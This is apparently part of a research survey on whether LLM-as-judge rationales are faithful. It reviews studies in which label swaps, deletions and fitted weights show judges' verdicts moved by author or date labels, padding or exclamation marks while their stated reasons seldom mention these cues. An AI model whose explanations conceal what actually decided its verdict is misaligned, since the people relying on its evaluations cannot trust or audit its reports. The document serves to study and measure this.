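Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 to scores of 3, 4 and 5 when Emily signs the message about the shift, and 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 when Greg signs it. The mean scores are 4.25 and 4.00. The printed score is 4 both times, and the two rationales could be identical, so the effect shows only in the probabilities.

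If the average difference over the 100 messages is also 0.25 points, with a standard deviation of 0.80, its standard error is 0.08, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect of 0.31. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which changed one detail at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, estimated that run-to-run noise alone produces an effect of about 0.09 with 100 respondents. It also warns that a tiny shift can produce a large standardised effect if it is the same for everyone, so the researcher should report the difference in points too. If the name moves the scores but the rationales never mention it, the rationales are unfaithful in at least that respect.

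A researcher can test a reason the judge gives by deleting the passage it cites. If the rationale cites the good wishes, the researcher removes that sentence, has the judge rate the message again, and compares the change in score with the change from removing an uncited sentence of similar length. A larger drop from removing the cited sentence is evidence that it affected the score. If the score does not drop, the result is harder to interpret, because either the thanks or the good wishes alone may be enough for a 4. Both sentences could then contribute to the judge's impression even though deleting either one leaves the score unchanged.

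Editing the trait cue keeps the message natural. A researcher might change "Thanks so much" to "Thanks" in one version, replace the exclamation mark with a full stop in another, and compare how far each edit moves the score. If the exclamation mark matters most but the rationale mentions only gratitude, the rationale leaves out the main cause. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes this comparison for concepts in questions, checking whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are also the ones its explanations mention.

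With a reason-first judge, the researcher can also keep the message the same but replace the judge's analysis with one that calls the message brisk and dutiful. If the score doesn't change, the written analysis probably has little influence on it. If the score falls, the analysis does influence it, but the test still doesn't explain why the judge would have called the message warm.

The closest experiment with judges is *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which swapped the reference answers that judges were supposed to use when grading answers to factual questions. Accuracy dropped substantially, and judges often rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference. A plausible explanation is that the models' own knowledge overrode the reference. A judge has no stored fact about how warm a new message is, so a swapped analysis might influence it more.

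### Labels that change preferences between stories

Experiments with author labels on creative writing come closest to the test with names. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations. After each pair, they added a label for each text, saying, for example, that its author was human or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked the models to choose again. GPT-4o chose the first story in 77% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and in 61% when the labels were swapped.

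The 16-point difference means that at least 16 of the 100 choices depended on the label. The number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the rationales had mentioned the label whenever it decided the choice, at least 16% of them would have mentioned the date, but none did.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels. The table shows the results for the stories. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points towards the label named in the heading, followed by the percentage of rationales that mentioned the label.

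| Judge | Educated author | Written in 2025 | Male author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 / 1.5 | 16 / 0 | −2 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 / 3 | 9 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 / 6.5 | 31 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 / 13 | 29 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 / 1.5 | 71 / 0 | −6 / 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 / 5.5 | 14 / 0 | −2 / 0 |

Education and date often affected the choice far more than the stated reasons suggested. GPT-4o's figures for dates are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs rather than a replication.

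A label can also appear often in rationales without having much effect on the model's choices, so counting mentions can overstate its influence. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points overall.

The small shifts for gender are reassuring about story quality, but they don't show that "Emily" and "Greg" would get the same warmth score. Stereotypes about who is warm differ from stereotypes about who writes well. A sentence stating the author's gender is also more conspicuous than a signature, so it might prompt a model to avoid discriminating.

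All these judges had to give their choice before a short reason. The results are therefore strong evidence that reasons given after a choice can miss the cue that decided it, but they provide little evidence about whether writing the reasons first would help.

### *Faithful or Fabricated?* and evidence fixed before scoring

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a way to make judges depend less on such labels. They built a collection of 1,000 summaries of texts on subjects from business to mathematics. Judges nearly always preferred summaries by language models to those by traditional programs that extract sentences, so labels could rarely change the verdict. For most experiments, Tapwal and colleagues therefore used pairs of paraphrases written by the same language model. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

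Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary has the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", for a traditional program.
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides under Flip, then sees the Truth labels and can revise its verdict.

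With the paraphrases, even the Truth labels are partly false, because a language model wrote both summaries.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three methods of judging summaries. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria method, the prompt also names accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations or references to exact passages, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it can no longer change, and the totals determine the verdict.

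The paper describes the criteria method as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but its printed prompt puts the verdict first and the explanation after. If the experiment used that prompt, only Proof-Before-Preference asked for reasons before the verdict.

The table averages the published counts over the five judges. In each cell, the first number is the share of verdicts that favoured summary 1, and the second is the share of ties.

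| Condition | Baseline | Criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 50.6% / 0% | 14.5% / 76.3% | 5.4% / 89.3% |
| Truth | 92.2% / 0% | 78.6% / 14.4% | 5.8% / 88.7% |
| Flip | 86.2% / 0% | 78.1% / 14.0% | 5.7% / 88.7% |
| Placebo | 75.8% / 0% | 57.7% / 15.8% | 5.9% / 88.5% |

Adding labels sharply changed the baseline's verdicts but barely changed those of Proof-Before-Preference. The criteria method recognised most of the ties without labels but few with them. In the Reveal-After condition, the baseline changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. The criteria method did so in 76% to 82% of cases, and Proof-Before-Preference in 5% to 22%.

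The Flip results don't fit a simple preference for one label. Summary 1 carried the "LLM" label under Truth and should have carried "TradML" under Flip, yet the judges favoured it almost as often under Flip. The paper describes the baseline's anchoring under Flip as strong in one place and negligible in another. Labels of any kind may have strengthened a preference for summary 1, or someone may have made a coding error. The labels changed the verdicts, but the data don't show which label the judges preferred.

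For shifts in verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues use two main measures. The label-directed shift, LDS, is the increase in the share of verdicts that the label favours, compared with Blind. Label anchoring in outcomes, LAO, is that shift as a fraction of all the increases:

LAO = LDS / (LDS + OLS + TS).

OLS is any increase in verdicts for the other summary, and TS is any increase in ties. LAO doesn't measure the size of the shift. For Qwen2.5-7B under Truth, the baseline had an LDS of 0.290 and no other increase, so its LAO was 1. Proof-Before-Preference had an LDS of 0.010 and an OLS of 0.003. Its LAO was still high, at 0.77, even though these increases amounted to about 13 verdicts per thousand.

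The researchers measured how much the explanations shifted in pairs where the verdict was the same under Blind and Flip. They turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated explanation drift as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. The reported drift was about 0.75 to 0.81. Taken literally, this would mean the two explanations were close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when they support the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

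The other measure of rationales scores an explanation 1 if it is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite label. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43. Explanations that leaned at random would average 0.5, so without a comparison with Blind, 0.43 isn't evidence that the explanations lean towards the favoured label. The study's evidence on verdicts is much stronger than its evidence on rationales.

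Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text, which moved 4% to 11% of the baseline's verdicts towards the padded summary, 9% to 14% of the criteria method's, and at most 2% of Proof-Before-Preference's. Explanations matched the cue, for example by praising the padding as detail, in 30% to 55% of cases for the baseline, 48% to 70% for the criteria method and 15% to 26% for Proof-Before-Preference. Results were similar when they made one summary sound more confident. Naming criteria such as completeness and fluency may have given the judge more ways to justify a preference for length or confidence.

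Fixing the evidence first therefore looks promising, but much of its stability comes from ties. Two near-identical summaries can easily get the same whole-number scores, and a method that always declared a tie would pass this test, just as it would pass SAGE. Tapwal and colleagues don't break down their results for clearly unequal summaries by method, so we don't know how often Proof-Before-Preference would miss a real difference. The printed prompt also includes the labels, which could influence the notes. In a warmth rating, quoting the thanks first would stop a judge from choosing a quotation to suit its score, but the signature could still affect which phrase it quotes.

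### A formal condition that doesn't suit reason-first judging

Tapwal and colleagues give a formal condition for a faithful explanation. With r for the verdict, X for the relevant evidence in the texts and e for the explanation, it is

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

Once the evidence is known, seeing the explanation must not change the probability of any verdict. This requirement is meant to rule out explanations that introduce or reflect a hidden influence. In reason-first judging, however, the explanation is supposed to inform the verdict.

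Suppose half of a judge's analyses of a message focus on its thanks and lead to a 4 with probability 0.9, while the other half focus on its brevity and lead to a 4 with probability 0.3. The overall probability of a 4 is 0.6, but once the analysis is known, it is 0.9 or 0.3. The condition therefore fails even if each analysis states exactly what moved the score. A judge that ignored its own analysis could satisfy the condition.

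Rationales written after the rating can fail it too. A rationale that begins "I gave this a 4 because" reveals the score, so the probability of a 4 given that rationale is 1.

The experiments use cue invariance as the standard instead, partly because the formal condition is hard to check directly. If an irrelevant cue changes and the texts don't, the verdict and the measurable properties of the explanation should stay the same. For example, changing "Emily" to "Greg" should affect neither the warmth score nor the analysis before it. This standard works for either format.

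Cue invariance isn't the same as faithfulness, though. If the name lowers the score, a rationale that mentions this changes too, but one that leaves the name out does not, so the less informative rationale does better on the test. Marioriyad and colleagues avoided this problem by counting acknowledgments. Tapwal and colleagues themselves describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

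### Deleting the sentences a model names

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used deletion to compare SHAP with the reasons that language models give. SHAP estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. It is based on Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part over the different orders in which the parts could be added.

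Suppose the two-sentence message scores 3.0 for warmth with neither sentence, 4.0 with only the thanks, 3.6 with only the good wishes and 4.2 with both. Adding the thanks raises the score by 1.0 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.8. Adding the good wishes raises it by 0.6 or 0.2, so their Shapley value is 0.4. The two values add up to the whole rise of 1.2 points. Deleting only the good wishes from the full message would lower the score by 0.2.

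Bueno and colleagues used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine language models scored 1,230 segments and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the ten most influential sentences in each. The researchers also trained eight smaller models, including versions of BERT, to predict the ratings, and used SHAP to find the sentences that influenced those predictions.

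They then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the segment after each deletion. The table shows the average change in score per deletion for six models, with random sentences of similar length as a control.

| Model | Source of the list | Listed sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
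| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own answer | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answer | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | Its own answer | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the average changes only weakly support this. They were 0.018 points for the eight trained models with SHAP and 0.017 for the nine language models with their own lists. Qwen3 235B's list had the largest effect of all, about 0.39 points over ten deletions.

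SHAP does better in the comparison when each change is measured against the spread of that model's scores. DeBERTaV3 large gave nearly every segment a similar score, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its total change of 0.05 points was about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral Small's change of 0.03 points was 0.04 standard deviations. The average can also understate a list's importance, because the effects of deleting a sentence that raised the score and one that lowered it cancel out.

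The SHAP lists and the language models' lists shared only one or two of their ten sentences. The researchers ran SHAP only on the trained models, so this could just mean that different models use different evidence. But deleting the top SHAP sentence often caused a large, immediate change in a language model's score too. Given the small overlap, that sentence was probably often missing from the language model's own list, so the deletions are a stronger sign that those lists were incomplete.

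None of the models scored the lessons well. Giving every segment the median score would have given a mean absolute error of 0.96 points, equal to the best trained model's and slightly lower than the best language model's 1.02. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) suggests that low accuracy may explain some inconclusive findings about faithfulness, so a test with better judges could have a different result. Bueno and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting sentences disrupts a conversation.

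The lists also differ from ordinary rationales because they test only whether a model can identify the sentences that influenced it. That is relevant to judges that quote a phrase as evidence of warmth, but it doesn't show whether an analysis written before the score affected that score.

### The weights behind a verdict

A rationale can name the right qualities and still omit how much each one counted. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans that pass different criteria in a rubric. Plan A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights, and plan B wins by the same margin under another set that the rubric equally allows. A judge that picks a winner has to favour some weighting, but its rationale may never state one.

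Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, infer these weights from the judges' choices. They had 21 judges choose between two responses in 50,013 pairs and separately compare the responses on 87 attributes, including warmth, empathy, politeness and formality. For each judge, they then fitted a model of the form

Pr(A wins) ≈ σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ).

Here dₖ is 1 if response A has more of attribute k, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no stable answer. The weight wₖ reflects how strongly that attribute predicts the judge's choice, b allows for a general preference, and σ turns the total into a probability.

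Suppose two judges agree that message A is warmer and message B is more concise, and b is 0 for both. If the first judge gives warmth a weight of 1.0 and conciseness a weight of 0.4, it has a 65% chance of choosing A. If the second gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.9, it has a 35% chance. The judges could describe the messages in the same words and still choose differently.

On 11,524 pairs that Cao and colleagues selected for disagreement, two judges made the same overall choice 49.8% of the time on average but agreed on attributes 84.3% of the time. Agreement on the overall choice had to be low because the selected pairs were only those where at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict were in the minority. If 21 judges split 14 to 7, for example, only 112 of the 210 possible pairings of judges agree, or 53%. On the full collection, agreement was 74.0% for the overall choice and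 88.2% for attributes.

A filter also raises the attribute figure. The figure counts a comparison only if each of the two judges gave the same answer when the order of the responses was swapped, which was true of 18.7% of attribute comparisons in the selected pairs. The overall choices weren't filtered this way. When Cao and colleagues counted unstable attribute answers as a third category, judges agreed more on overall choices than on attributes, with an average kappa across 19 judges of 0.491 versus 0.425.

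The weights are still informative. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from different halves of the data and got very similar results (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), while the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness, so if its rationales regularly put correctness first, that would be a reason to doubt them.

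Cao and colleagues didn't examine rationales, so they haven't shown such a mismatch. They also caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation. Closely related attributes such as warmth, friendliness and empathy often rise together, so the choices alone may not show which of them mattered. A natural extension would be to fit the same model to a judge's personality scores, using the cues in each text as the attributes.

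Listing criteria in the prompt doesn't determine how much weight the judge gives each one. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric with six attributes that mattered for the reference labels, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the weights it gave to attributes moved slightly further from those that best predicted the labels. A structured prompt for rating warmth could likewise improve a judge's scores even if the judge still gave more weight to exclamation marks than to thanks.

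### What a doubtful rationale is still good for

A judge's rationale can point to a problem with the judge even if nobody has shown that the rationale is faithful. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The models had to convey what the speaker meant rather than repeat the wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations and explained its scores, and trained people rated 60 of the interpretations.

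The researchers then read the judge's explanations where it disagreed most with the human raters. In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaimed "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation described the interviewer as astonished. The raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness, which here means staying close to the source. The judge's explanation was that the interpretation introduced information "not explicitly stated". It also criticised another well-liked interpretation, which inferred a teacher's frustration with unreliable software, for going beyond the original content.

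These explanations suggest that the judge is too literal and penalises inferences the task calls for. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring criteria, because the judge's definition of faithfulness favours staying within the context, while the human average also covered nuance and coherence. But the judge wasn't consistently strict. When a speaker answered "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", the judge gave full marks to an interpretation about extensive experience as an educator, which the human raters scored 2.22.

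The task is closer to judging tone than most tests of rationales are, because hearing astonishment in "oh my god, that's a lot" requires a reader to go beyond the literal words. A judge that interprets messages too literally might rate one as cool because the writer never states any affection. If the judge gave that reason, a researcher could test it by adding an explicit "I really appreciate you" to messages that readers already find warm, and checking whether the judge's scores rise much more than the readers' do. Han and colleagues did not run such a test. They chose the most extreme disagreements to examine, so their examples don't show how often the judge was too literal.
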